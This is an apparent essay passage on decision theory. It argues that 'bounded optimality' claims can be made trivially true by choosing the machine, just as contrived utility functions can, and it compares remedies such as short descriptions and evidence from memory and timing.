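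Unlike choosing a utility function, choosing the machine removes the alternatives without changing any scores. A program that resigns on its first move scores no points in an ordinary tournament. With a utility function that rewards resigning at once, it gets the highest possible score and its rivals get nothing. On a machine that can run only this program, it still scores no points, but it is optimal because there is no other program to compare it with.

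Calling an agent "optimal for its machine" therefore leaves open how well it does, and it may do terribly. A contrived utility function hides this, because the agent does perfectly by that standard.

People can also examine the machine by timing it, measuring its memory and trying other programs on it. Input and output alone may not be enough, because a lookup table can imitate any function on a finite set of inputs. But *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that we can exclude a table if we know the size of the program. A program that calculates a function stays the same length however many inputs we try, while a table needs an entry for each. For instance, 8 megabytes can hold about 67 million yes-or-no answers, so an 8-megabyte program that correctly answers 100 million different yes-or-no questions can't be reading each answer from a plain table.

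Dreier's question and Grace's look at internal preferences are the closest equivalents to a stopwatch for a utility function over histories. Both can provide evidence, but neither is as straightforward to use.

### Which remedies carry over

The remedies people have proposed for contrived utility functions don't all work for bounded optimality.

| Remedy | Utility over histories is free | Environments are free | Machine is free |
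|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer short descriptions | Excludes long lists of rewarded actions, but not "it likes twitching" | Excludes long lists of punished departures, but not "twitching pays" | Excludes machines built around one long program, but not "it can only twitch" |
| Count only outcomes | Works if the final state keeps no record of actions and the beliefs are fixed | Doesn't help, because an environment can turn actions into outcomes | Doesn't help |
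| Watch the agent in many situations | Doesn't help, because each situation is part of the history | Doesn't help if every situation may have its own rewards | Helps if the memory is known |
| Look for independent evidence | Needs an account of what counts as a preference | Rules, surroundings and training data | Speed, memory and other programs that run on it |

Requiring short descriptions carries over best to bounded optimality, because the rigged environments and the one-program machine each contain a copy of the behaviour, just as the contrived utility function does. The requirement helps less when the behaviour is as simple as twitching, since a copy of it is also short.

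We can learn more than the table suggests by offering the agent many choices between gambles on whole histories, but only if we assume that it doesn't care about the offers themselves. The need for this assumption is Dreier's problem again. Expected utility theory restricts how preferences between gambles fit together, but each offer is itself an event in the agent's history. If utility may depend on which gambles we offer, any set of answers is still optimal.

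When the observer is free to choose the machine, we must separately require that the machine can run other combinations of the operations we have seen it use. This requirement ruled out some of Russell and Subramanian's lists of rules even when the observer could choose which rules the machine had. Utility functions have no equivalent requirement, because someone who likes apples on Monday need not like them on Tuesday.

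### Better placed and worse placed

The objection has less force against bounded optimality in one respect, because a claim about a known machine rules out some behaviour even if the utility function can be anything. The 8-megabyte computer, for example, can't produce most agent functions, while claiming only that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't exclude any. However, those functions are excluded entirely by the machine's limits, not by the word "optimal".

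Bounded optimality is more open to the objection in another respect, because it leaves more for the observer to choose. Suppose we agree that someone cares only about which fruit they get and knows exactly what is on offer. If they pay to swap one fruit for another, then for a third, then for the first again, they aren't maximising expected utility. But they may still be bounded-optimal on some machine, such as one that can compare two fruits but can't rank three consistently. Restricting what the person cares about is enough to make the claim about expected utility testable, but the claim about bounded optimality also requires evidence about their memory or reasoning.

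Defenders of coherence arguments face the same difficulty once they allow for the effort of becoming coherent. Shah noted that a very intelligent agent may leave an inconsistency alone because fixing it isn't worthwhile. The claim is then about bounded optimality, and the effort of fixing the inconsistency is a new free parameter. Someone who loses three cents each time they go round the circle loses $30 in 1,000 rounds. If they knew they would face all those offers and still didn't change, they are bounded-optimal only if avoiding the effort of changing was worth at least $30 to them. After a million rounds, that figure is $30,000. An observer who had valued the effort at $50 beforehand would have to admit that the person wasn't bounded-optimal, but an observer who hadn't named a figure could always assume one high enough.
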